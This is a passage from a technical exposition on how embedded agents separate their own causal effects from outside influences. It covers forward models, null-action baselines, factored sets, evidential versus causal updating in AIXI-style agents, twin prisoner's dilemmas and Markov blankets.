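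Time order helps with part of the problem, because a reading that comes before an output cannot be an effect of it. The machine can therefore check whether its outputs also correlate with earlier readings. If they do, and it did not use those readings to choose its outputs, something else must connect them. In the numerical example, if the same fluctuation covers the readings just before and just after the output, the sensor will also read "on" 74% of the time before a signal.

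But time order cannot show that a later reading is an effect. People are easily misled by timing. *Causality in the human niche* describes someone who hears a loud noise just as a light goes off and briefly takes the noise to be the cause. A machine can also get the order wrong if one of its channels is slower than another, because signals may reach its memory in a different order from the events.

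### Reafference and forward models

Animals constantly have to separate their own effects from outside events. Reafference is sensory input caused by an agent's own action, and exafference is sensory input that comes from outside. The terms go back to the biologist Erich von Holst, whose work Wilkins and Stathis (2023) review in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*. For example, your skin and joints produce reafference when you shake a branch, while the same receptors produce exafference when you rest your hand on a branch that the wind is shaking.

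Von Holst and a colleague studied how flies distinguish visual motion they cause themselves from motion caused by something else. When they put a fly inside a rotating striped cylinder, it turned to compensate for the apparent motion. When the fly turned on its own inside a stationary cylinder, the stripes moved across its eyes in much the same way, but it did not correct for the motion. The researchers then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, effectively swapping its eyes. When this fly moved on its own, it overcompensated and began to spin. This suggests that a fly normally adjusts for the visual motion its own movement will produce, and that after the rotation it adjusted in the wrong direction.

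Later researchers explained such results with a comparison like the one in Milburn and Shrapnel's machine. The nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy, and a forward model uses the copy and the current state to predict the next sensory input. The system attributes any difference between the prediction and the actual input to outside events.

The comparison does not explain how the forward model learns to predict only the agent's own effects. An agent always receives reafference and exafference mixed together. In the numerical example, a forward model trained on the machine's records would correctly predict a 74% chance of an "on" reading after a signal, but the machine would attribute to its signal readings that the fluctuation caused.

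In an example from Wilkins and Stathis, researchers trained a two-legged robot's forward model on flat ground, and the robot then used the model's prediction errors to keep its balance on slopes. This worked, but the model had also learned the effect of gravity, which the robot's actions do not cause. What the robot treated as its own effect therefore depended on where it was trained, and Wilkins and Stathis note that it would lose its balance on Mars.

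### Doing nothing as a baseline

Their own method models outside events explicitly. One of the agent's actions must be a null action, written ∅, that amounts to doing nothing. In a video game, this is the absence of any button press. The agent's effect is then the difference between what it expects to observe after an action and what it expects to observe after doing nothing in the same situation:

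δ(a | X=x) = E[X'(a) | X=x] − E[X'(∅) | X=x]

Suppose an agent tries to step into a neighbouring space that may be occupied. The action moves it one space if it can see that the space is free, and changes nothing if the space is occupied. An average over all situations would hide this difference, so Wilkins and Stathis concentrate on the action's effect given a particular observation.

An agent can learn to separate its own effects from outside influences by using a single neural network that predicts how the observation will change, given the current observation and an action. The network's prediction for the null action estimates the outside influence. Subtracting this from its prediction for the chosen action gives an estimate of the agent's own effect. Training compares only the sum of the two estimates with the actual total change, so nobody has to label which changes the agent caused.

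Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, where an agent pushes a cart to balance a pole, the network attributed gravity to outside influence and learned that a push immediately affects only velocities. In the Atari game Freeway, where the agent controls a chicken crossing a road, the network separated the chicken's movement from the cars'. In the third, the agent stood on a rotating platform and could also turn its own view. Even when the two rotations cancelled out and the view hardly changed, the network estimated the effect of each. The platform's colour indicated which way it would turn next, which made the outside influence easier to predict.

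These tests satisfied the assumption of no hidden action confounding, because the agent chose using only its current observation. Wilkins and Stathis say this assumption may be unrealistic for animals, because the state of the body can affect an action while the animal is carrying it out. In the numerical example, silence is the natural null action, and the method would estimate the effect of the signal as 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, although the true effect is zero. Doing nothing is a useful baseline, but the agent has to do nothing on occasions comparable to those when it acts. Using an internal coin to decide whether to act is one way to arrange that.

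Corcoll and Vicente objected in 2020 that the null action, doing nothing, also has effects. Wilkins and Stathis reply that, by definition, whatever follows the null action belongs to the environment. That is consistent, but it makes what counts as the agent's effect depend on which action the designer chooses as null. Wilkins and Stathis suggest using the action that takes the least energy. For a robot arm holding a cup, this would mean switching off the motors, and the cup's fall would then count as an outside event.

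Their definition also covers only the next observation, so in Cartpole the speed left over from an earlier push counts as outside influence, although the agent caused it. For future work, they suggest measuring delayed effects by having the agent act once, do nothing for several steps, and compare the result with that of doing nothing throughout.

### A simulated infant and a mobile

Infants learn about their own effects within months of birth. In a classic experiment, researchers tie a string from a baby's leg to a mobile above the crib, and the baby learns to kick to make it move. In *From Kicking to Causality*, Xu and Triesch (2025) simulated this with a virtual infant lying on its back. It could see the mobile through one eye and sense its own joint angles. Every 600 milliseconds, it chose whether to move each of 12 joints in its arms and legs, and the direction of each movement was random.

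For the first 500 steps, the mobile was not attached to the infant. An invisible rope then connected it to one of the infant's limbs for 1,500 steps and was removed for the last 500. In half of the experiment, a random external force also shook the mobile constantly.

The infant learned by reinforcement, and Xu and Triesch compared several rewards. One was the distance the mobile moved, and another was the amount of change in a compressed representation of what the infant saw. Their own proposal, the Causal Action Influence Score, compares what the infant sees after an action with what it sees in general:

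C(a) = W(p(h | a), p(h))

Here, h is the compressed image, and W is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If an action makes no difference to what follows, the distributions match and the score is zero. The infant learned both distributions as it went along.

When nothing else moved the mobile, infants learned to move the attached limb with any of the three rewards. When the random force was present, the rewards for movement and visual change were high whether or not the rope was attached. Only the influence score was higher for the attached limb, and only the infants that used it learned to move that limb.

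Xu and Triesch then added a reward for surprise, the gap between what the infant expected to see and what it saw. With this combined reward, the infant briefly kicked more after the rope was removed. Psychologists call this an extinction burst, and it also occurs in real infants when a familiar effect suddenly stops.

The random force was independent of the infant's actions, so it was noise and not a common cause, although Xu and Triesch describe it as a confounder and the score as causal inference. The experiment shows that the score can find a real effect in a noisy environment, but not that it can reject a false effect when something hidden drives both the action and what follows.

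Judging by the formula, it could not. The formula uses p(h | a), the distribution on occasions when the infant happened to act, rather than p(h | do(a)). In the numerical example, the probability of an "on" reading is 0.74 after a signal and 0.5 overall, so the score would be 0.24 for a signal with no effect.

The infant's choices also depended on what it saw and on the position of its body. If it kicked more often when the mobile was already swinging, the view after a kick would differ from the average view even without a rope. The score cannot rule this out because it compares the view after an action with the average over all occasions, regardless of starting state. The bias was probably small in this simulation, since the infant's choices were partly random and the unattached limbs kept low scores. Comparing occasions with the same starting state would better test the effect of an intervention.

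The score has another odd property. The overall distribution p(h) includes the occasions on which the infant took the action, and it follows that

C(a) = (1 − P(a)) · W(p(h | a), p(h | not a))

An infant that kicks half the time gets a score equal to half the distance between kicking and not kicking, and one that kicks 90% of the time gets a tenth of that distance. The score falls as the infant acts on what it has learned and kicks more often, even though its control over the mobile stays the same.

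### When the variables are not given

All of these methods start from a list of variables, such as an output, a sensor reading and an inclination. An embedded agent may have only a record of the states it has found the world in, without being told which variables to describe them with. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that standard causal inference gets much of its power from the choice of variables, and develops a theory that does not assume the variables are given.

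The theory starts with a finite set of possible outcomes. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into groups, with one group for each value. A factorization is a set of variables for which every way of choosing one value for each variable picks out exactly one outcome. A finite factored set is the set of outcomes together with a factorization.

The machine has four possible outcomes at each step, because its output, A, and its sensor reading, S, can each take two values. A and S together form a factorization. So do A and a new variable, E, which records whether the output and the reading agree. For example, if the machine emitted a signal and the two agree, the sensor must be on. S and E form a third factorization, and the fourth consists of a single variable that separates all four outcomes. A set of eight outcomes has 1,681 factorizations.

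Garrabrant defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. If the factors are A and E, the history of A contains only A, while the history of S contains both, so A comes strictly before S. If the factors are S and E, S comes strictly before A.

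An agent can use its data to decide between these orders because factors in this theory are always independent of each other. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution the factorization allows, and that the same holds conditional on a third variable. The agent can therefore look for independences and work out which orders are compatible with them.

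Suppose the machine emits a signal 30% of the time, and the sensor matches the output with probability 0.8 whether or not the machine emits. Let A be whether the machine emits, S whether the sensor is on, and E whether the two agree. E is then independent of A, but not of S, because A and S agree 63% of the time when the sensor is on and 90% of the time when it is off. If the independence of A and E reflects the underlying structure, A must come strictly before S. A causal graph of A and S alone could not determine this order, because an arrow in either direction would fit the same data.

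The method fails on the original example, where A and S are each 1 half the time and agree with probability 0.74 whatever the value of either. E looks independent of each, but no factored set can make it orthogonal to both unless E is constant. *Alignment Newsletter #163* (Alignment Newsletter Podcast, 2021) describes a similar exception for fair coins and attributes it to the special probability of 0.5. If fluctuations occurred 30% of the time instead, no two of A, S and E would be independent, so the method would have no independence among them to work from.

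An agent can know the correct order and still not know what its output causes. Suppose a fluctuation occurs 30% of the time, the output copies it exactly, and the sensor matches it with probability 0.8. The records are the same as those of the machine that emits 30% of the time, and A still comes before S, in the sense that everything that determines A also helps to determine S. But forcing the output would not change the reading, because the sensor responds to the fluctuation. To find out whether A affects S, the machine needs a coin or some other source of independent variation.

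The theory instead offers a way to compare possible variables. In Garrabrant's example, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with its number and colour chosen independently. The symbol can also be described by its number and whether it is "bleen", meaning a blue 0 or a green 1. This description loses no information, but bleenness depends on both number and colour. If the agent finds from the data that number and colour are independent and that bleenness is not independent of either, it has a reason to treat number and colour as more basic.

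Garrabrant also uses factored sets to define observation without referring to an input channel. An agent observes an event if its choice cannot affect whether the event occurs, and affects what the agent cares about only if the event occurs. For example, a robot's choice of what to do if it rains does not affect the weather and does not matter on a dry day, so the robot can make that choice as if it were raining.

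Garrabrant presents this application as speculative. The main results cover only finite sets, and he leaves open whether a computer could always decide if a given order follows from a given set of independences.

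## Whether an agent should learn from its own choices

An agent with a joint model predicts its own actions as well as its observations. After each observation, the agent shifts its beliefs towards the hypotheses that best predicted it. It could do the same after each action, because its hypotheses also assign probabilities to actions, but researchers disagree about whether it should.

We can see how much difference this makes by reusing the numbers from the earlier example. Suppose a factory makes two types of machine, and a machine's type is fixed, unlike the power fluctuation in that example, which came and went. A type 1 machine emits its signal on 90% of steps, and its sensor reads "on" 80% of the time. For a type 2 machine, the figures are 10% and 20%. The signal still has no effect on the sensor. The machine doesn't know its type and initially gives each type a probability of 0.5.

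Now the machine emits its signal. Under ordinary conditioning, it multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a machine of that type would emit, then rescales:

P(type 1 | A=1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The machine is 90% sure of its type before it has observed anything. The alternative is the intervention posterior, which updates on observations only and holds the agent's own actions fixed. It leaves the probability at 0.5. If the sensor then reads "on", both rules take the reading into account, but from different starting points:

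| Rule | Probability of type 1 after the signal | After the signal and an "on" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Intervention posterior | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two rules also make different predictions about the sensor reading. After the signal but before the reading, ordinary conditioning gives "on" a probability of 0.74, while the intervention posterior gives it 0.5.

### The case against counting actions

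Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues that an agent's own actions are choices and so cannot be evidence for it. His agent resembles AIXI in considering every program of a very broad class and giving shorter ones more initial weight. But each of his programs generates the whole history, actions included. The probability that a program p gives to a history is therefore a product with one factor for each action and one for each observation. Treating the actions as interventions removes their factors and leaves

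w(p | history) ∝ w(p) · Π_k p(o_k | earlier history, a_k)

Here w(p) is the program's initial weight, a_k and o_k are the k-th action and observation, and ∝ means "proportional to". The actions still matter because each observation's probability depends on the action before it. Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by p(a_k | earlier history) at every step.

This agent has no built-in reward to maximise. It chooses its next action at random, using the average of what the programs predict it will do:

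P(next action = a) = Σ_p p(a | history) · w(p | history)

It can do this by picking one program according to the current weights and doing what that program would do next, much like the Thompson sampling in the casino example.

Ortega shows why actions should not count as evidence by considering two programs that assign the same probabilities to observations and differ only in how they act, so no observation can favour one over the other. Suppose p emits a signal 90% of the time, q emits one 10% of the time, and the two start with equal weight. The agent's first output is then equally likely to be a signal or silence. If it emits a signal and uses ordinary conditioning, the weight of p rises to 0.9, and it emits again with probability 0.82. A second signal raises the weight of p to about 0.99. The agent is now almost certain of p, but two silences would have made it just as certain of q.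 Trained sequence models can make a similar mistake. Under the intervention posterior, the two weights stay equal for as long as the agent runs.

The argument is convincing for an agent that chooses in this way, because the agent drew its first action with probability one half whichever program is right about the world. The action therefore couldn't carry information about which program is right. The argument applies less clearly to a machine whose type influences what it emits.

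### Learning what to do from others

An agent that can't learn from its own behaviour will never find out whether to follow p or q if both predict the same observations. Ortega solves this by letting the agent see what others do in its position.

In his setup, the agent and the world take turns writing on one stream of symbols. At certain points, a coin decides which of them writes next. For example, the world might write a long series of questions and usually supply the answers, but sometimes leave an answer to the agent. An answer from the world is an observation, so it counts as evidence. When the agent has to answer, Ortega compares its answer with the one the world would have written. He proves that

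total expected divergence ≤ r · ln(1/w(μ))

where μ is the program that really generates the world's symbols, w(μ) is its initial weight, and r is an upper limit on the odds that the coin selects the agent. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the agent's probabilities for its answer with the world's.

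The left side adds up the divergence over every question the agent answers. Since the total is finite, the agent can be badly wrong only a finite number of times. If every question has a single right answer, the same expression also limits the expected number of mistakes. With a fair coin and an initial weight of 2^(−100), the limit is about 69 mistakes. If the coin leaves nine questions in ten to the agent, the limit is nine times as high, because the agent sees fewer answers for each one it gives.

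The proof uses a version of a classic result about Solomonoff's universal predictor, on which AIXI is also based, to limit how much the agent's predictions can fall short on the answers the world supplies. The coin makes the questions left to the agent comparable with the ones the world answered, so the same limit applies to them.

The second part depends heavily on the coin, which may be influenced by what the agent has already seen but not by the answer the world is about to give. A teacher who demonstrated the easy problems and set the hard ones as a test would break this condition. The agent also must not be able to tell beforehand who will answer. Otherwise, a program that answers correctly when the world is writing and incorrectly when the agent is writing would fit all the evidence.

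Other assumptions are harder to satisfy in practice. The program μ must be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent must sample from distributions that a computer can only approximate from below. Ortega also says that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. It guarantees that the agent will come to act as the world would have acted, so the agent's behavior will be only as good as the examples it learns from.

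### The case for counting actions

Meulemans and colleagues take the opposite view. Their agents have hypotheses about the universe, and each hypothesis λ describes both the agent and everything around it. The agent updates after its action and again after its observation:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, o) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(o | h, a) / ρ(o | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, and ρ is the average of all the hypotheses, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The first line is the step that took the machine from 0.5 to 0.9.

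Their reason is that an agent and parts of its surroundings often have a common cause. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, and two animals may share genes. Designers who have never met may arrive at the same solution to a problem. An agent that doesn't know how similar systems behave can learn something about them from its own actions.

Learning from its own choices only makes a difference if the agent's prior beliefs link its policy to its environment. For hypotheses that give every action and observation nonzero probability, Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent without such links behaves exactly like one whose beliefs about policy and environment are separate. In the factory example, suppose a machine's emission rate and its sensor's sensitivity were unrelated, with all four combinations equally likely. Emitting a signal would still make the machine 90% sure that it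 is the kind that emits often. But it would learn nothing about its sensor, so the probability of an "on" reading would stay at 0.5.

They measure the link by comparing the probability of a hypothesis with the product of the probabilities of its two parts:

S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where π is the policy and ν is the environment. With two types of machine, this is log(0.5/0.25), or one bit. With four equally likely combinations, it is zero.

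An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will tend to believe in such links from the start. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because the description of the first agent can be reused. But the links may not be real in a particular case, and a strong simplicity prior could lead an agent to see copies of itself where there are none.

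### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The disagreement extends to how an agent should choose. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken. It evaluates each action with P(o | h, a), so the action can count as evidence. Causal decision theory evaluates actions by their effects, using P(o | h, do(a)). Ortega describes his update rule as the learning counterpart of causal decision theory.

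Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The fit with current models is a good reason to study agents that use this theory, but it doesn't show that they reason correctly.

The standard test case is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

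A causal reasoner treats the twin's choice as unaffected by its own. If the twin cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 2q points on average and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1, so defecting is better by one point whatever q is.

An evidential reasoner notes that the twin runs the same program on the same inputs and will therefore make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 2 points, because both cooperate, and defecting is worth 1, because both defect. If the twin makes the same choice only with probability s, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 2s and defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so cooperating is better when s is above 0.75.

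The causal reasoner can object that the twin's choice doesn't depend on this agent's choice, so cooperating gives away a point. The evidential reasoner can reply that two causal reasoners end up with 1 point each, and two evidential reasoners with 2 each. Both statements are correct. The causal calculation holds one choice fixed and changes the other, which can't happen as long as both players run the same program on the same inputs.

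### How an agent could discover a copy

In the basic version, the agent knows that it faces a copy. Meulemans and colleagues also work through a repeated version in which the agent has to find this out. Each player cares only about the reward in the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other's policy having been drawn independently from the same pool. The players are in fact copies, so they always make the same move.

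Suppose both have defected for k rounds. Let m_k be the chance that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected every time. If the players are copies, only one policy had to be of this kind, and if they are independent, two did. The odds that the other player is a copy are therefore

α · m_k : (1 − α) · m_k²

which simplifies to α : (1 − α) · m_k. As the rounds go by, m_k falls and the odds rise. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating gains a point if the other player is a copy and loses a point otherwise, so it switches to cooperation once it thinks a copy is more likely than not. If α is 0.1, this happens when m_k drops below 1/9. If policies that always defect make up more than a ninth of the pool, it never happens, and the players defect forever.

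This result depends on the agent counting its own actions as evidence. With the same prior, an agent that used the intervention posterior would update only on the other player's moves. Both hypotheses give those moves the same probability, m_k, so the agent's belief that it faces a copy would stay at α forever, even if the other player matched it a thousand times. Ignoring one's own actions is therefore a real disadvantage, at least for agents with hypotheses of this form.

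An agent without a model of itself can also cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent the extra hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does. The agent then switches to cooperation above the same threshold for α, because it believes that its choice causes the other player's. That belief is false, but nothing the agent observes contradicts it. An observer therefore couldn't tell from cooperation alone whether an agent was treating its choice as evidence of the other player's choice or as a cause of it.

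### An agent among its own hypotheses

These agents' predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if their prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the process that generates the history. With such a prior, the agents' predictions converge with probability 1 to those of the true process, even if the world keeps changing.

The condition is much harder to meet for an embedded agent than for a dualistic one, which only needs a correct hypothesis about its environment. An embedded agent needs a correct hypothesis about a universe that contains the agent itself, including its prior and its way of planning. If the designer changes the prior, the agent may act differently, which changes the universe that the prior has to include.

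The same circular problem arises when two agents model each other. Suppose agent 2's hypotheses leave out agent 1's real policy. Adding it might change how agent 2 behaves, and agent 1's hypotheses might not include the new behaviour. Adding that behaviour could then change agent 1. Avoiding this requires a set of hypotheses that already includes the policies of the agents who use it.

The set of environments that AIXI considers contains only those that a computer can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that, so none of these environments can contain another AIXI.

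A reflective oracle is a mathematical device for escaping this circle. It is an imaginary component that programs can query to find out whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than q. The given program may itself consult the oracle, so a program could query whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids this paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

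Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. An agent that uses one can consider universes containing agents like itself, because its own behaviour is no harder to compute than that of the worlds it considers. Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents with joint models. They also propose a different oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of the agent's own mixture of hypotheses. This version requires all agents to share a prior. It also limits how many questions an agent can ask before each action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

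A program that keeps improving its answers can approximate some reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as a strong point in favour of the approach, but note that the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power. The oracles show that an agent can consistently include itself among its hypotheses, but not how a machine with limited memory could do so.

### Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI

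Wyeth and Hutter study what happens without a reflective oracle. Their agent, joint AIXI, gives AIXI a joint model in the most direct way, by applying a single universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if one program had generated them all. It then plans as well as it can using the conditional probabilities of observations given actions. Hypotheses that predicted its actions gain weight, so it is a kind of evidential reasoner.

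The test uses about the simplest possible environment, one that copies each action back to the agent as its next observation. Yet some sequences of actions prevent joint AIXI's model from learning to predict this copying. On these sequences, the probability the model gives to the whole series of correct observations falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses, and that hypothesis gains weight whatever the agent does.

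The failure arises partly because the universal distribution includes programs that stop or get stuck, which means its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling them to add up to 1, called normalisation, solves the problem for deterministic environments. The model's probability for the correct observation then approaches 1 for any sequence of actions, as long as the interaction doesn't end. So in the copying environment, the original model had assigned the missing probability to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong observation. Whether normalisation also helps in environments that involve chance is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

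The harmful sequences have to be uncomputable. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there are few useful guarantees about what it will do. Wyeth and Hutter's proof therefore treats the actions as if an opponent had picked them. The result shows that nothing in joint AIXI's learning rule protects it from harmful sequences, but the agent might never choose one in practice.

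In an aside, they describe another way to use the same hypotheses, in which only observations change the weights. This is essentially the intervention posterior, applied to a slightly different set of programs from Ortega's. They show that, up to a constant factor, this version gives any series of observations at least as much probability as either joint AIXI's model or ordinary AIXI's does. It can therefore learn the copying environment whatever the actions are. This is a good argument for leaving actions out of the evidence when predicting observations, if nothing is known about where the actions come from.

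Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from its own actions, but only about its policy. It has separate beliefs about its environment, which it updates only from its observations, and it assumes that its policy and environment are independent. At each step, it picks the action that looks best if it then behaves as it predicts it will. Under some further conditions, its choices approach those of AIXI, which plans the whole future at once.

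| Agent | Do its actions change its beliefs about its own policy? | Do they change its beliefs about its environment? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | It has no such beliefs | No |
| Ortega's agent | No | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | No |
| Joint AIXI | Yes | Yes |
| The agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Yes | Yes, if their prior links the two |

Independence protects Self-AIXI from drawing conclusions about the world from its own behaviour. But it also prevents Self-AIXI from representing that another agent is its copy. In the factory example, Self-AIXI would correctly learn how often it emits, but would never use this to work out how sensitive its sensor is.

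### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

Agents that predict themselves also have a problem with options they expect to reject. Its best-known form is the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss. An agent that knows its own source code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. Before choosing, it looks for a proof of what each option would yield.

Suppose the agent finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. It then takes the $5. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. The agent doesn't take the $10, so it is true that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. Finding the proof would therefore make its conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, if it can be proved that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then the statement itself can be proved. So the agent may really find this proof and take the $5 instead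 of the $10.

The equivalent problem with probabilities is that Emmy has to divide by zero when she is certain she won't take an action. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent's model gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Adding one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

This makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be bad. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it is working normally, in which case it will take the five. It assigns the remaining 0.1% to a fault that will make it take the ten and tear it up. Conditional on taking the ten, the fault is certain, so the ten appears to be worth nothing. The agent takes the five, as it predicted. Under the intervention posterior, considering the ten doesn't make the fault more likely, so the ten is worth 0.999 ×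 $10, or $9.99, and the agent takes it.

The intervention posterior can do this because each hypothesis includes a prediction of what would follow from every action, even actions it predicts the agent will never take. Ortega's programs have this property by definition. But if the agent never takes the ten, no observation will test the predictions about it, and a hypothesis that is wrong about the ten keeps its weight. Leaving actions out of the evidence removes the agent's reason to be suspicious of the ten but provides no information about the ten itself.

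The same gap affects cooperation between twins. Suppose both players are certain to cooperate, and one considers defecting. Meulemans and colleagues fill in the missing probability by imagining a very small chance of defection and letting it shrink to zero. If the imagined defections are always mutual, defecting looks bad. If only one player ever defects, the other still cooperates, and defecting looks worth 3 points. Both assumptions are consistent with everything the players see. For more general environments, where agents also have to learn what reward follows an action, Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that the agents' observations never contradict and that make every policy in the set look like the best choice.

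Exploration is the usual remedy, but here it may measure the wrong quantity. If one twin occasionally defects because of a private coin flip, it will find that the other keeps cooperating. This shows the causal effect of forcing one twin's action, but not what the other twin does when the first decides to defect after deliberating. If both twins generated their coin flips with the same pseudo-random generator and the same seed, they would defect together, and each would find that the other defects when it does.

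### When a choice is real evidence

In the factory example, the right rule depends on how the machine came to emit. Suppose the factory makes equal numbers of each type. If each machine emits at the rate for its type, 0.9 is right, and the intervention posterior leaves out useful information. If every machine instead chooses whether to emit by flipping a coin, the two types emit equally often, and 0.5 is right.

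An action is evidence about a factor if that factor helped cause the action in a way the agent hasn't already accounted for. The earlier condition for learning effects, P(u | a, k) = P(u | k), where k is what the agent knows before acting, describes the opposite case. When it holds, the action adds no evidence about u, and the two rules agree if the agent's hypotheses are accurate. For example, suppose a machine's type affects its output only through an inclination that the machine observes. It should become 90% sure of its type when it observes the inclination, and whether it then follows the inclination is no further evidence.

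Ortega's agent meets the condition because it chooses using only its visible history and its own random draws. Hypotheses in which the world helps determine its choices are wrong about where those choices come from. Ordinary conditioning would treat the connection they describe as real.

Planning can also destroy a real connection. Suppose an "on" reading earns the factory machines a reward. An evidential reasoner that trusted the original rates would expect "on" readings to be more common after a signal than after silence, so it would emit. Machines of both types would reason this way, so all of them would emit, half the sensors would read "on", and the signal would no longer be evidence of a machine's type. The rates of 90% and 10% described machines that didn't plan. Once they plan, neither hypothesis is true, so the prior has no grain of truth. A machine that could learn its real behaviour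 would discover that it always emits and would stop treating the signal as good news.

The twins' case is different because their shared way of planning is the common cause of their choices. If a designer changes how the program makes decisions, both players change and their choices still match. Their choices would also stay connected if a player observed its own inclination, because its twin shares whatever process decides whether to follow that inclination.

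An agent can use its past choices, which are acts in Pearl's terms, as evidence and still treat the choice it is considering now as an intervention. A factory machine that did this would learn its type from the signals it had emitted of its own accord, but it wouldn't emit another just to get good news about its type. In the repeated game, such an agent could discover that the other player was its copy and would still defect, because it would treat its next move as unconnected to the copy's. Evidential and causal reasoners could agree on everything the agent had learned up to that point and still disagree about that move.

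## What the boundary of a machine can mean

In every example so far, someone had already decided which signals were the machine's outputs and which were its inputs. Making that decision draws a boundary around the machine, and "boundary" can mean at least four things:

| Boundary | Definition | How an outside observer could find it | What the agent lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casing | The surface that encloses the machine's parts | By looking and measuring | Usually, a sensor that reaches its own casing |
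| Interface | The channels through which the machine and its surroundings exchange signals | From the wiring plan, or by testing each channel | A way to check that there are no other channels |
| Markov blanket | A set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside | By recording the variables on both sides | Records of the outside variables |
| Causal border | The edge of a group of parts that constrain one another as a whole, more strongly than slightly larger or smaller groups do | By intervening on every part, or from a correct model of the parts | The ability to set its own parts at will |

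In one machine, these may all be in different places. Whether any of them marks the agent's self is a separate question.

### The casing and the interface

The machine with the power fluctuation has a metal box as its casing, and its interface is one output and one sensor. The fluctuation reaches the controller along the power cable, which also passes through the box. The cable isn't part of the interface because nobody meant it to carry signals. A program that runs on several servers has an interface but no single casing.

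The agent uses its interface constantly, but it can't tell from its inputs whether the list of channels is complete. Lewandowski and colleagues' condition for the standard loop requires a complete list of inputs, and the power cable violates this condition.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a statistical version of a complete interface. It is central to the free energy principle, a theory of living systems associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* defines it for internal states μ, external states η and blanket states b:

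p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

Once you know the state of the blanket, you can't learn anything more about the outside by examining the inside. A brain's blanket would consist of its sensory receptors and muscles.

The blanket consists of sensory states and active states. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* distinguishes them by two rules: internal states do not cause sensory states, and external states do not cause active states. A processor that warms its own thermometer breaks the first rule, and the arrow U → A, from the power fluctuation to the output, breaks the second.

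However, the equation can hold even when the arrows include a hidden route from the outside to the inside. Suppose that the fluctuation influences the machine's inclination, as in the earlier example, and that the machine overrides its inclination at random on 20% of steps. Among the steps with a signal and an "on" reading, a fluctuation is present 97% of the time if the machine was inclined to emit and 31% of the time if it wasn't. The inclination therefore carries information about the outside that the output and sensor don't, so they are not a blanket. If the machine instead always follows its inclination, the output already reveals the inclination and the equation holds, although the fluctuation still influences the inclination by the same hidden route.

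The equation can also fail when there is no hidden route. Suppose a coin flip inside the machine determines each output. One step later, the machine stores that output in memory, and a lamp outside, which the sensor can't see, displays it. The memory and the lamp always match because both record the previous output, but the current output gives no information about the previous one. The inside and the outside are therefore strongly correlated given the current state of the interface, although neither affects the other directly.

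Writers on the free energy principle have often assumed that a Markov blanket arises when the inside and outside of a system are not directly connected. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) traces this assumption to causal graphs without loops, where a simple rule identifies the blanket from the arrows. It questions whether the rule applies to systems that constantly influence, and are influenced by, their surroundings.

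### Adding time and direction

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, includes time and direction in the definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He represents the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the past affects the future only through the present state. He divides the world's state into four parts, with no gaps or overlaps. The viscera, V, are the inside, and the environment, E, is the outside. Between them are the active boundary, A, which the viscera mostly control, and the passive boundary, P, which the environment mostly controls.

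Critch measures how much influence crosses without using the proper channel. With a prime for the next step, the two leaks are:

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

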